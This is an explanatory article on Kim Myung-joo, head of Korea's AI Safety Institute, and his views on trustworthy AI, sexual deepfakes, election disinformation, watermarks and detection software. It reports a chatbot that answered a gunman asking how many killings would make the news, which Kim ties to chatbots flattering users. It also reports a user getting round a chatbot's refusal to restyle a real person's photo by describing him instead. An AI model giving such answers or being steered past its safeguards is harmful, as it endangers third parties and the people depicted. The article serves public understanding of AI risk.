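# Kim Myung-joo on deepfakes, election disinformation and trustworthy AI

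## Who Kim Myung-joo is and what he means by trustworthy AI

Kim Myung-joo (김명주, also romanised Kim Myuhng-joo) is a South Korean computer scientist and AI ethicist. Since November 2024 he has been the first director of the Korea AI Safety Institute, a public research body that evaluates AI risks but cannot license or ban products. Before that, he was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. He was publishing on AI ethics by 2017.

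Most of his recent warnings concern generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing data. People can use it to make deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos in which a real person seems to do or say something they did not. In 2026 he has also spoken about AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using outside services, so a mistake can delete a file or spend money. His ideal is trustworthy AI, which usually means AI whose design, testing and operation give people good reason to rely on it. His own version is more specific and grew out of his work on ethics codes.

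### Career and the Korean guidelines

Kim earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Seoul National University. According to *AISI Leadership*, Korea AISI's profile of him, he has worked in security and digital ethics for more than 30 years. He helped found the Korea Society of Internet Ethics in 2012 and later became its president, and since 2019 he has led the research centre Right AI with Security & Ethics (RAISE). The government appointed him as an expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum under the OECD. Korea AISI credits him with "significant contributions" to the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, but does not specify them.

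His best-documented contribution is Seoul PACT, a set of ethical principles that the institute calls Korea's first AI ethics declaration. Kim set it out in *Seoul PACT* (2019), which he wrote alone. He objected that most ethics codes at the time addressed only developers. He also thought the codes started from so many principles that a ministry or company could not easily work out rules for its own situation.

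Kim cut the principles to four: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. He then divided the people concerned into developers, suppliers and users, and wrote 38 guidelines for them to apply. The roles can overlap. A public agency that offers citizens an AI service is a supplier, but if its staff work with the system it is also a user, so the guidelines for both roles apply to it. As a worked example, Kim derived a full set of guidelines for the Korean government ahead of its use of AI in online services.

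It is much harder to establish whether Kim helped draft the national AI ethics standards of 2020. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced them in *과기정통부, 사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020), with three basic principles (human dignity, the common good of society, and the fitness of technology for its purpose) and ten requirements, including publicness, accountability and transparency. Controllability has no heading of its own, but under "safety" the ministry asks developers to let users control a system that is plainly going wrong. The standards look a lot like Seoul PACT, which Kim wrote, but this is weak evidence that he helped draft them, because accountability and transparency appear in ethics codes everywhere. The ministry wrote that a research group of AI and ethics experts prepared the draft but named none of them, and the institute's profile of Kim doesn't mention the 2020 standards.

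The government has since revised those standards in the joint ministries' *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), dated 21 August. A week earlier, officials presenting the draft stressed the ethics of users as well as providers, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026). Kim had pressed the same point seven years before, which again shows that he agreed with the principles, not that he wrote them. Choi Woo-seok, the ministry official who presented the draft, described the principles as a way to make further regulation unnecessary if people follow them.

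### Why conscience matters to him

The title of Kim's book, *AI는 양심이 없다* (AI Has No Conscience), states its thesis. The reasoning that best fits that title is in *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship* (2025), slides he presented as director. He compares ethics and law as ways of restraining a new technology. Ethics is preventive, broad and based on conscience, while law is specific and comes after the fact. He adds that new digital technologies are irreversible and that technical fixes also have limits. He quotes the German jurist Georg Jellinek, who saw law as the minimum of ethics, and proposes that regulation and legislation should follow once ethics has matured.

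Together, the title and slides suggest that some harms cannot be undone and that law usually comes after them, so something has to restrain people beforehand. Conscience partly does this in humans, but a machine has no conscience, so the restraint has to come from the people who build, offer and use it.

In a talk on 9 September 2026, according to Yeon Ji-an (2026) in *"몇 명 죽여야 뉴스 나와?"…AI가 답했다, 커지는 'AI 안전' 경고*, Kim described a gunman who had asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to make the news, and got an answer. Kim said that chatbots flatter their users to satisfy them, and that this can become a threat to other people. The details need some care, because Yeon placed the attack in Canada, yet the question was about news coverage in "50 states".

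Developers can train a system without a conscience to refuse some requests, but users can sometimes get around the refusal, as an example in Kim's slides shows. A chatbot declines to redraw a photograph of a real person in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, citing its policy on identifiable faces. It then offers to work from a general description, and the user describes a professor with glasses, a suit and a bow tie. The example suggests why Kim wants people to keep some duties for themselves, although it doesn't show that every safeguard is so easy to get around.

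He has named several of these duties. In a November 2026 ZDNet Korea interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, he said that someone must decide in advance what information an agent may reach and which tasks it may run. That job falls mainly to developers and the companies operating the service. Users have to approve steps that are hard to reverse. They also need what he calls AI literacy, which in his slides combines ethics with AI skills. In one slide, on plagiarism by AI, he asks whether people should accept a checking tool's results unconditionally.

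### Eight questions about trust

The same slides contain Kim's fullest account of what makes AI trustworthy. He lists three kinds of AI in the order they became common and gives a question and a principle for each.

| Kind of AI | Kim's question | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative (it judges, scores or sorts) | Will it treat people fairly? | Fairness |
| | Can people accept its decisions? | Explainability |
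| | Who is responsible for an accident? | Accountability |
| | Is it safe and reliable? | Safety |
| Generative | Does it plagiarise or infringe copyright? | Copyright |
| | Can people tell its output from the real thing? | Transparency |
| | Will human culture become less diverse? | Diversity |
| General-purpose | Will humans still be able to control it later? | Controllability |

Kim illustrates fairness with a British case from August 2020, when a grading model replaced the A-level school-leaving exams. In his September 2026 talk, as Yeon reported, he said the model had given private-school pupils higher marks than state-school pupils. He linked this to a proposal to let AI mark written answers in Korea's university entrance exam, and asked how anyone would guarantee a fair result. His argument implies that anyone introducing such a grader should first give pupils evidence that it treats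 them equally.

He demands logs of the instructions an agent received and the actions it took, which serve both explainability and accountability. In the interview with Kim Dong-won, he argued that investigators need these logs to find out whether the user gave a bad instruction or the AI misjudged. Safety requires tests before release, so that developers can find and fix weaknesses before anyone gets hurt.

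The generative principles have more to do with culture. On copyright, Kim points to plagiarism in AI output, from word-for-word copying to paraphrase and borrowed ideas, and infers that the training data very probably infringes copyright too. For transparency, he has looked to labels and watermarks (visible or hidden marks in content that identify it as AI-made). He told reporters at the institute's opening that safety institutes were exchanging these techniques, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Diversity is partly a matter of language. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* reports that he announced research with Japan and Singapore into why AI answers the same question differently across languages and cultural settings.

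Controllability has the plainest example. An agent should stop and wait for a person's approval before it deletes an important file or spends money.

Kim's list grew from four principles in 2019 to eight in 2025, but the eight no longer include publicness. A draft "Korean AI risk map" in the same slides does include it, along with the other three Seoul PACT principles and robustness. Kim does not define publicness there, but the ministry's 2020 standards used the same Korean word, 공공성, to mean that AI should serve the common interest as well as private happiness. Accountability, controllability and transparency are on every version of the list, and they are probably the safest guide to what he means by trust.

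### Trustworthy AI and "AI safety"

Many researchers use "AI safety" more narrowly, to mean preventing severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. They worry about models that help someone build a biological weapon or that escape human control. Kim includes these dangers. His slides follow the *International AI Safety Report 2025* in sorting risks into malfunctions (including loss of control), malicious use (including information about weapons of mass destruction) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs, privacy and copyright).

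The two ideas are still distinct, and passing a test for one is little evidence that a model would pass a test for the other. A model could refuse every request about weapons and still mark state-school pupils down. It could also teach a stranger to make nerve gas, even if it were fair, well labelled and easy to explain.

Korean law includes trust in its definition of AI safety. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which Kim reproduces in his slides, defines "AI safety" as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from AI-related risks and the basis of trust in an AI society is maintained. Two other governments have dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Kim's timeline records that Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and that the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

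A definition this broad calls for very different experts, since it covers copyright, addiction and chemical weapons. Kim Myung-joo told Kim Dong-won that his institute could not carry out every safety evaluation and that specialist companies should take on particular fields.

### The institute and its legal role

The ministry appointed Kim on 12 November 2024. The official announcement presented him as an expert in ethical and trustworthy AI, as summarised in MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024). His three-year term ends on 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024).

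The institute opened in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, on 27 November. It followed up on the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where leaders from Korea, Britain and eight other nations adopted a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. At the opening, Kim said, "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency," in The Asia Business Daily's translation. He said the institute would help Korean companies reduce the risks that hold them back in global competition. He had already talked to European officials about exempting Korean firms that comply with Korean AI law from some of the rules on entering the European market.

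The AI Basic Act had not yet passed, and Kim said that day that he hoped it would. Article 12 now permits the science minister to run the institute and gives it six tasks:

- to define and analyse risks to AI safety
- to study safety policy
- to study criteria and methods of evaluation
- to study safety technology and standards
- to cooperate with other countries
- to support the measures that make AI systems safe under Article 32

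None of the six lets the institute license a product, fine a company or halt a release. Two years after it opened, Kim told Kim Dong-won that the institute supplies evidence and that companies and the government make the decisions. He also acknowledged that companies don't invite an evaluator in just because it wants to come, so he wants to secure access to unreleased models through diplomacy and formal rules. The institute depends on companies' cooperation, and those with the most to hide have the least to gain from working with it.

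### His statements, 2024 to 2026

Kim made all of the following statements as director.

- **27 November 2024**, at the opening: the institute will collaborate and not regulate; safety institutes abroad are discussing deepfakes, labels and watermarks.
- **January 2025**, in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*: even AI companies do not fully understand the dangers hidden in their systems.
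- **22 October 2025**, in an interview with Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*: safety institutes are moving from theoretical threats towards malicious use.
- **Autumn 2025**, in the slides on digital citizenship: deepfakes raise the question of whether people can live in a society where trust has collapsed.
- **9 September 2026**, at the AI World conference in Seoul: safety is part of what this generation owes the next.
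- **19 November 2026**, to ZDNet Korea: AI agents can harm people who never used them.

Kim's 2024 statements above all come from one day, fifteen days after his appointment, when a ministry was opening a new institute and reporters had come to cover it. The Asia Business Daily's headline was about international cooperation and The Korea Times's was about the launch, and neither paper led with a warning. Kim also mentioned that the government had already set aside money for deepfake countermeasures in 2025, so officials were taking that danger seriously before his institute had tested anything. The evidence for 2024 therefore does not show that he warned early and few people listened.

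The 2019 paper shows that Kim was already expressing his main principles as a professor, before he took office. There is no good measure of his audience in either role. Korea AISI credits him with notably raising public understanding of AI ethics through Seoul PACT, but offers no survey or figure to support this.

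## Sexual deepfakes and the case for education and responsibility

When Kim took office in November 2024, sexual deepfakes had been a national scandal for three months. The legal researcher Minji Kim, in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, dates the scandal's start to 19 August, when cases began to emerge, first at universities.

### How the abuse worked

Offenders usually began with an everyday photograph of someone they knew and used software to put her face on a naked body or into a sexual scene. That September, Choi Kyung-jin of Gachon University told a regulators' forum that anyone could now do this quickly and for free, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake, Victims Unable to Restore Daily Life*. Offenders shared the deepfakes on Telegram, a messaging service whose overseas servers make users hard to trace. One room, which targeted women from Inha University,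 had about 1,200 participants. According to Asia Business Daily's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate*, members also posted the women's contact details, student numbers and faked recordings of their voices.

In the Seoul National University case, a graduate surnamed Park made and distributed sexual deepfakes of at least 61 women between July 2021 and April 2024, according to Daum News' *SNU graduate sentenced to 10 years in prison over deepfakes*. Twelve of the women had studied at the university with him. He made around 2,000 items from ordinary pictures of the women, including wedding photographs. A second graduate, Kang, made more from photographs that Park sent him. For years the women didn't know who was responsible, and they came to distrust the men around them.

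Police caught Park with the help of Won Eun-ji, who had exposed another Telegram abuse ring in 2020. She posed as a man and spent more than two years winning his trust, then arranged a meeting on 3 April 2024, where officers arrested him. On 30 October the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Park to ten years in prison and Kang to four. The men blamed depression and ADHD, but the court said they had taken precautions against an investigation, so they knew they were committing a crime.

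Many other offenders were schoolchildren. The Korea Times' *Deepfake crisis at schools (1)* describes a 17-year-old in Osan, near Seoul, who learned from a stranger on Instagram that a former classmate had made explicit images of her. She gave up her plan to become a dancer. The boy's punishment was 30 hours of training in preventing sex crimes. In another case, a teacher recognised the photograph in a deepfake as one she had shared only in a class group chat. Police closed the case without finding the offender.

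### What the figures count

Published totals differ because they cover different periods and count different things. The main sources for the years around 2024 are Minji Kim, The Korea Times and *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report by Baek Mi-yeon and Park Bo-ram (2025) for Gyeonggi Province's women and family foundation. The newest numbers come from *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다*, a ZDNet Korea article by Kim Min-a and An Hee-jung (2026).

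| Period | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Reports to police | 180 | Baek and Park |
| January to about late September 2024 | Reports to police | 812 | Minji Kim |
| | Arrests | 387 | Minji Kim |
| 1 January to 25 October 2024 | Reports to police | 964 | The Korea Times |
| | Suspects caught | 506, of whom 411 (81.2%) were teenagers | The Korea Times |
| 2024 | Cases at the national victim support centre | 1,384 | Kim Min-a and An |
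| 2025 | Cases at the same centre | 1,616 | Kim Min-a and An |
| 2024 | Regulator's takedown requests | 23,107 | Baek and Park |
| 2026, to October | Regulator's takedown requests | 19,197 | Kim Min-a and An |

Baek and Park give 964 as the police figure for the whole of 2024. This is probably a mistake, since 964 was the count to 25 October. The rise from 180 also overstates how much the crime grew. Police began a crackdown on 28 August, and 367 of the first 812 reports arrived in about the first month, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

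Figures from victim support and the regulator for 2025 and 2026 give no sign that the problem has gone away. Cases at the centre rose by 16.8% in 2025, although 871 of the 1,616 people were already receiving help before that year. People in their teens and twenties made up 91.2%. If the 2026 takedown count runs to the end of October, the year is on course to match 2024. Takedown requests depend partly on how hard the regulator looks, so they're a rough guide to how many images people make.

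### What Kim has said

Kim was a professor at a women's university when the scandal broke in the summer of 2024, but no known interview from that summer shows what he thought caused it or what he wanted schools and parents to do. His documented remarks on the subject that year date from the institute's opening on 27 November, when he said it would run safety evaluations on deepfakes. The Asia Business Daily that day listed deepfakes under human misuse of AI, separately from malfunctions and loss of control.

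He returned to the subject in his 2025 slides. One slide groups digital sex crimes with fake news and fake election posters under his question about a society where trust has collapsed, and includes press cuttings from the last days of August 2024. He raised the collapse of trust again in his talk on 9 September 2026, calling it a national risk when AI causes it, according to Yeon Ji-an's longer account. He argued that once people can't tell real from fake, distrust becomes expensive and a country can quickly fall into confusion.

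His case for public education is general, but it fits sexual deepfakes well. It rests on his view that ethics can prevent harm that law addresses only afterwards. He also stresses "ethical imagination" without defining it. Here it would presumably mean a boy imagining what will happen to his classmate before he makes the image. In Osan, no punishment could have recalled the pictures, so education that prevented them would have done more good.

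Kim places only part of the burden on users. The slides distinguish companies that develop AI, companies that build services on it, users, and people whom AI affects. A deepfake victim belongs to the last group, because she may never have used the software. In November 2026 he told Kim Dong-won that a system to respond immediately when citizens are harmed was urgently needed. The institute plans to open a portal, early in 2027 at the soonest, where people can report AI risks and get information or a referral. It has also recruited 80 volunteers to report AI errors and dangers, and it checks their reports and passes them on to the companies concerned.

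The portal may add little for victims of sexual deepfakes, since the national support centre already requests deletions, watches for reposts and refers people to the police. It could be more useful to the institute, if reports show which tools people are abusing.

### Does teaching change behaviour?

Schools were already trying what Kim recommends in general terms. In September 2024, Busan's education office held a special prevention week and taught pupils, staff and parents. Officials were enthusiastic, but that is not evidence that the lessons work.

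A small Korean project offers some encouragement. Jung Hwang, Eunjeong Choe and Jeonghye Han had primary-school pupils use commercial deepfake apps in ethics lessons, which they describe in *Development and Application of Ethics Education STEAM Projects using DeepFake Apps* (2021). The pupils' scores for ethical awareness rose significantly on a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people will do from their attitudes, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. However, such a questionnaire measures what children think and intend, and they can learn the right answers without behaving any better.

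Baek and Park are sceptical of the usual lessons, which explain the types of offence and tell pupils how to avoid becoming victims or offenders. They cite a 2024 education ministry survey in which teenagers already understood that digital sex crimes were wrong and hurt people. Yet in a 2023 survey, 19.3% of young people had committed a digital sexual offence, and most of them had also been victims. The comparison is loose because the surveys took place in different years and the second covers far more than deepfakes, but it suggests that ignorance is not the main problem. Park and Kang weren't ignorant, since they took precautions against the police.

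Baek and Park would address pupils as bystanders instead. Someone who finds a friend's image online often writes to ask, "Is this you?" The message is usually kind, but after several, the victim may be afraid to look at her phone. Pupils should learn to ask a support centre how to help, or to report the image themselves. Adults would have to back them up. In Osan, a victim's friend swore at the boy who had made the images. He reported her for bullying, and the school gave her four hours of community service.

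In the ministry's survey, 85.5% of pupils named education and awareness as necessary for prevention, 79.8% named quick and certain punishment, and only 17.8% named continued attention from parents. Minji Kim writes that police must normally notify a minor's guardians, and that some victims decide not to report when they hear this. Teaching parents how to react could therefore lead more victims to report, whatever its effect on prevention.

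None of this evidence shows that lessons reduce the number of deepfakes. Kim's argument for prevention is sound, but it gives schools little guidance on what to teach. The bystander approach is a more promising starting point than explaining the rules again, and researchers should test it by measuring incidents as well as attitudes.

### The laws of autumn 2024

The National Assembly passed two sets of amendments, on 26 September and 14 November 2024. The September revision made it a crime to possess, save or watch a sexual deepfake, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of about $22,000, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea banned deepfakes. Is that a realistic solution for the US?*. Making one for private use also became a crime, because prosecutors no longer had to show that the maker meant to distribute it.

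Lawmakers also raised the maximum sentences for making and distributing deepfakes and provided for the confiscation of profits. They extended undercover investigations, previously limited to cases with child victims, to those with adult victims. This last change may matter most. In the Seoul National University case, the court could impose ten years under an existing child protection law, but the authorities had lacked the offender's name for years, and a private citizen had done the undercover work. According to Minji Kim, police suspended 38.2% of their deepfake investigations in 2023, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crimes as a whole.

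The viewing offence is harder to enforce because viewing an image in a closed chat room leaves police less evidence than posting one. Some participants at the September forum doubted that the offence would work, but it could deter some people from joining such rooms even if convictions are rare.

Baek and Park point out two gaps that remained in the provision on false images. It doesn't cover an offender who posts a woman's ordinary photograph beside a sex video of somebody else so that viewers assume it's her, because nobody has merged the two. It also doesn't cover a sexual likeness that AI generates without an original picture. The second gap will matter more as image generators improve.

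### Who should answer for the tools and the platforms

Within a week of the first reports, lawyers were calling for the companies involved to do more. Donjon Kim (2024), in *Experts urge stronger regulation of AI suppliers to combat deepfake sexual crimes*, quotes a lawyer, Yang, who wanted suppliers of generative AI to set standards for potentially criminal output and supervise their members. Another lawyer, Oh Jeong-ik, wanted systems for tracing the people who make deepfakes and stronger duties for platforms.

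The experts at the September forum were more cautious. They agreed that rules should not be so strict that they infringe freedom of expression, and favoured "pinpoint regulation" of specific harms. Officials there planned to penalise platforms that file false reports on their removals, and to introduce marks that identify AI-made content. Hur's *Build an international body to stop deepfakes* describes how the wider government plan also relied on self-regulation by web portals.

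Two years later, the duties were still uneven. Park Seo-rin compared large Korean and foreign platforms in *웃고 넘긴 AI 딥페이크, 누군가에겐 범죄* (2026) and found that none had a separate reporting category for deepfakes. Naver, Korea's main web portal, removes them under the laws on sexual violence, child protection and online networks. Kakao, which runs the country's most popular messenger, concentrates on whether AI content carries the label required by the AI Basic Act. A label may stop viewers from being fooled, but it doesn't help a girl whose classmates are sharing a sexual picture of her that they may already know is fake.

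Speed matters more to her. The experts in Park Seo-rin's article preferred faster action on illegal content to regulating the technology. Baek and Park describe a 2025 American law that requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, and an Australian online safety regulator that can order removal within 24 hours. Korea could adopt a deadline without judging which image generators are acceptable. A deadline would work better on Instagram than in a private Telegram room, where the platform may never receive a complaint.

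Even with deadlines, the case for placing duties on suppliers would therefore remain strong, because they can block a request before any image exists. Kim's Seoul PACT principles support this by giving developers and suppliers their own duties. He also told Kim Dong-won that test results should inform decisions on whether to restrict dangerous functions. But he has set out no specific duty for the makers of face-swapping or undressing tools, and his institute cannot impose one.

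### The objection that the problem is misogyny

Women's groups had a more basic complaint about the official response. At a rally in Seoul on 6 September 2024, Kim Yeo-jin, head of the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, listed earlier scandals involving illegal filming and online sexual exploitation. After each one, she said, the state had passed laws and set up special teams, but something similar happened again. She said this was because officials had left out the core of the problem: gender power, misogyny and structural discrimination (speech in the rally's collected statements, *텔레그램 딥페이크 성폭력 대응 긴급집회 발언문 모음*, 2024).

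Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* describes men using deepfakes to control or blackmail women after a breakup, and reports criticism that the AI Basic Act overlooks gendered harm. In 2024, 97% of the 1,807 people the national centre helped with deepfakes were women or girls. This count is broader than the one in the table.

Misogyny explains who gets hurt much better than technology does, and the older scandals show that men abused women in this way long before they had AI. But misogyny explains the timing less well. Takedown requests rose from 473 in 2020 to 23,107 in 2024, and Korean men's hostility to women can't have grown that much in four years. Cheap tools made the abuse much easier, so making them harder to misuse should help even if attitudes stay the same.

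Kim's position partly addresses the objection. He attributes deepfakes to people misusing AI, and he looks to ethics as well as technical fixes. His slides list non-consensual sexual images among the risks of AI, and his draft risk map includes harm to rights and to the body. But on fairness, he asks whether AI will discriminate, which is a different problem from men using AI against women.

Kim Myung-joo's emphasis on trust fits sexual deepfakes less well than forged election posters, which do their damage by deceiving people. A sexual deepfake can humiliate a woman even when nobody believes it, so better ways of telling real from fake would not help her. To answer Kim Yeo-jin, his AI literacy education would have to cover consent and contempt for women. His slides mention consent only in lists of risks and do not mention contempt for women.

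## Election disinformation and the limits of labels and detection

### What Kim has said about elections

Kim made his clearest statement on election deepfakes in February 2024, when he was still a professor. In The Korea Times' *April 10 elections under threat from AI deepfake manipulation*, he said that AI-generated misinformation could significantly affect the views of swing voters and others. He said fake videos were still a bit complicated to make, but anyone could make a fake image with a phone app in about ten minutes. He expected political YouTubers and bloggers to use such images against politicians they disliked.

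He proposed no technical remedy in that article. He came closest at the institute's opening that November, when he described watermarks and labels as techniques that safety institutes were exchanging. He is not known to have chosen between the available safeguards or said which would suit an election.

A comment Kim Myung-joo made on 19 November 2026 suggests that he would not rely on detection alone. He was talking to Kim Dong-won about test-takers who might use AI glasses to cheat in the university entrance exam. He said that technologies keep combining in unexpected ways, so authorities who only chase them will always act too late. The same reasoning applies to software that recognises only the kinds of fake it was designed to detect.

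### Three votes under the 90-day ban

Korean politicians openly used AI in their campaigns before the law restricted it. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol and Lee Jae-myung both campaigned with AI avatars of themselves. After Yoon became president, fake videos showed him endorsing candidates in that year's local elections, and the National Election Commission could do little because the law set no penalty.

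Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee first leaned towards allowing AI content with a clear label. Jang Dong-hyeok, then a member, objected that fake videos were hard to define and easy to abuse, and the committee moved towards a ban. The revised Public Official Election Act took effect on 29 January 2024. For 90 days before a vote, nobody may campaign with AI-made audio, images or video that are difficult to distinguish from reality. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $37,000). Outside the 90 days, campaigners may use such material if they label it.

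The commission interprets the ban strictly. In April 2025 it told web portals that a video was illegal if there was even a slight possibility that voters would mistake it for reality, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. The interior minister reminded campaigners that labelling a video does not make it legal during the 90 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026).

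The ban applied to all three votes, although in 2024 it began only 72 days before polling. The first two totals below come from *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026), and the third from Korea JoongAng Daily.

| Vote | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary, 10 April 2024 | 388 | Illegal AI election items found online |
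| Presidential, 3 June 2025 | 10,510 | Illegal AI election items found online |
| Local, 3 June 2026 | 8,832 | Posts the commission had asked platforms to delete by 20 May |

The 2026 figure was growing by hundreds a day, so the final total probably passed that of 2025. Better tools must explain part of the huge rise after 2024, but the commission was also looking harder. It set up a special deepfake task force in April 2025 and has had a 440-member team for false information and defamation since December 2025.

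Surfshark, a cybersecurity company, found only 16 Korean election deepfakes in press reports since 2021, according to Kim Hyun-min (2026), in *전 세계 선거 딥페이크 27% 증가*. That still put Korea third in the world, behind the United States with 87 and India with 19. Surfshark's number is far smaller than the commission's because it counts only cases that made the news, while the commission counts posts, including obscure ones and possibly many copies of the same clip.

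The commission mostly deletes posts and seldom seeks a prosecution. By 20 May 2026 it had made two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation, and issued 32 warnings. One complaint concerned Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of Nam District in Ulsan. He had posted a fake news report, with an AI-made anchor, that TIME magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. The commission complained to police on 9 February, before the 90-day ban began, because the video contained false information. Park withdrew two weeks later.

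This was probably the first police report under the deepfake provisions during the 2026 campaign. Korea JoongAng Daily calls it the first under those provisions, but OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) records action against three people during the presidential race. Later that spring, police were investigating allegations that a campaign for governor of Gyeongnam had made deepfakes to defame an opponent, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026).

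The ban has clearly helped officials get election deepfakes removed, because it gave them a specific law to cite. In September 2024 the security expert Lim Jong-in told Hur that Telegram had deleted Korean deepfakes only when they broke the election law, and had done so within three days. At the time, officials had no such law to cite for sexual deepfakes.

### Did the fakes change any votes?

No known study has measured whether deepfakes changed votes in any of these elections. The number of fakes is a poor measure of their effect, because one well-timed clip could matter more than thousands of crude ones. Jeon Chang-bae, who heads an AI ethics association in Seoul, told The Korea Times that he worried most about a defamatory video posted the day before an election, when nobody would have time to check it.

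View counts are only a slightly better measure of influence. Choi (2025), in *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election*, reports that a 2025 video that appeared to show Yoon pulling a wig off Han Dong-hoon, a leading conservative, drew nearly 1.4 million views. Many viewers probably took it as a joke. Other images from that year's presidential race appeared to show Lee Jae-myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, writes that these images played on growing anti-Chinese feeling. The people most ready to believe them may already have opposed Lee Jae-myung.

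Kim's claim about swing voters is therefore a reasonable but untested prediction. In Choi's article, Bae Sang-hoon, a professor of police administration, made a similar prediction about voters without strong party ties. Research on health deepfakes offers some support. According to Sungkyunkwan University, Jiyoung Lee and Michael Hameleers found that such deepfakes strengthened false beliefs. But a voter can believe something false about a candidate and still vote the same way. To test Kim's claim, researchers would have to compare the reported votes of undecided voters who saw a fake with those of similar people who did not.

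### How labels, watermarks and signed records work

A visible label is a caption or logo on a picture, or a spoken notice in a recording. Voters can understand it without software, but anyone can crop it out, cover it or cut it from the audio.

A hidden watermark is harder to remove. With Google DeepMind's SynthID, the image generator adds a pattern of tiny changes that people can't see, and a matching tool later searches for it. SynthID also works on video and sound. Park Gwang-ha reports in *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'* (2026) that Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos and that it opened its checking tool to users worldwide in October 2026.

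Independent testers found that particular combinations of cropping and compression could erase the SynthID watermark. Re-encoding, which happens when an app saves a video again in a smaller or different format, could also erase it because the process discards fine detail. A larger problem is that many generators never add SynthID. If the tool finds no watermark, the clip may be genuine, or it may come from one of those generators.

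Watermarks can also make real recordings look fake. Park describes a September 2026 study of voice detectors whose training data had watermarks only on the synthetic speech. The detectors learned to look for the watermark instead of judging the voice. In a controlled experiment, their equal error rate, measured at the setting where a detector misclassifies real and fake voices at the same rate, rose from 16% to 75%. Guessing would give 50%. A politician could exploit this by adding a watermark to a genuine, embarrassing recording and calling it a deepfake. The researchers found that training on watermarked examples of both real and synthetic speech would reduce the problem.

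C2PA is the main standard for cryptographically signed records of a file's origin. A camera or editing program computes a digital fingerprint of the file, signs it with a secret key and attaches the result. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed entry for each change.

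The record is usually stored as data attached to the file, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and editing or re-encoding may remove it. A missing record therefore doesn't prove that a picture is fake, and a picture with a valid record can still mislead, since a real camera also signs photos of staged scenes.

In *AI 시대 디지털 신뢰 회복하려면* (Kim Mi-jung, 2026), a representative of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, proposes that secure chips sign recordings when a camera or microphone captures them. Some products already do this. The chips that run AI models could also sign the models' output, so that investigators with legal authority could trace a clip to the service that made it. Korea is well placed to try this because it makes chips, phones and image sensors. But the technology would take years to reach most devices, and older cameras would still produce genuine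 footage without signatures.

### How detection software works, and what 95% accuracy means

Detection software can check clips that carry no mark. Developers train it on many real and fake clips until it learns traces that separate them, such as unnatural textures or lips that don't match the sound. It then scores each new clip, and the operator decides how high a score counts as suspicious.

Detectors may miss fakes from a new generator because it can leave different traces. In a June 2026 review that Park reports, Irish researchers examined 50 detection methods across ten datasets. Performance on unfamiliar data fell by 10 to 15% according to one part of the paper and 15 to 20% according to its conclusion. Attackers who knew a detector's inner workings could fool undefended models in 81 to 96% of attempts.

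Language also affects detection accuracy. Han Jong-ki of Sejong University told Park that accuracy fell to between 35% and 53% on Korean speech with added noise. One method, which relied on a speech recognition model trained only on English, mistook 93% of genuine voices for fakes.

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly genuine clips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people post 1,000,000 election clips, 1,000 of them fake, and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 950 of the fakes, but it also flags 5% of the 999,000 genuine clips, which is 49,950. Fewer than one in fifty of the 50,900 flagged clips is fake. A commission that deleted every flagged clip would remove a large amount of legitimate political speech.

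Suppose reviewers first narrow the million clips to 10,000 doubtful ones, and all 1,000 fakes are still among them. The same detector flags 950 fakes and 450 genuine clips, so about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. That estimate is too optimistic, because reviewers would miss the most convincing fakes and the doubtful clips would be harder for the software too. But the example shows why detectors work better on a small set of suspicious clips than on everything people post.

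### Aegis and the 2026 model

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025) outlines the three stages the election commission uses to check a clip. Staff first watch and listen to it. If they can't decide whether it is a deepfake, they run it through software, mainly a program called Aegis, and check the result against other detectors. AI experts then make the final judgment.

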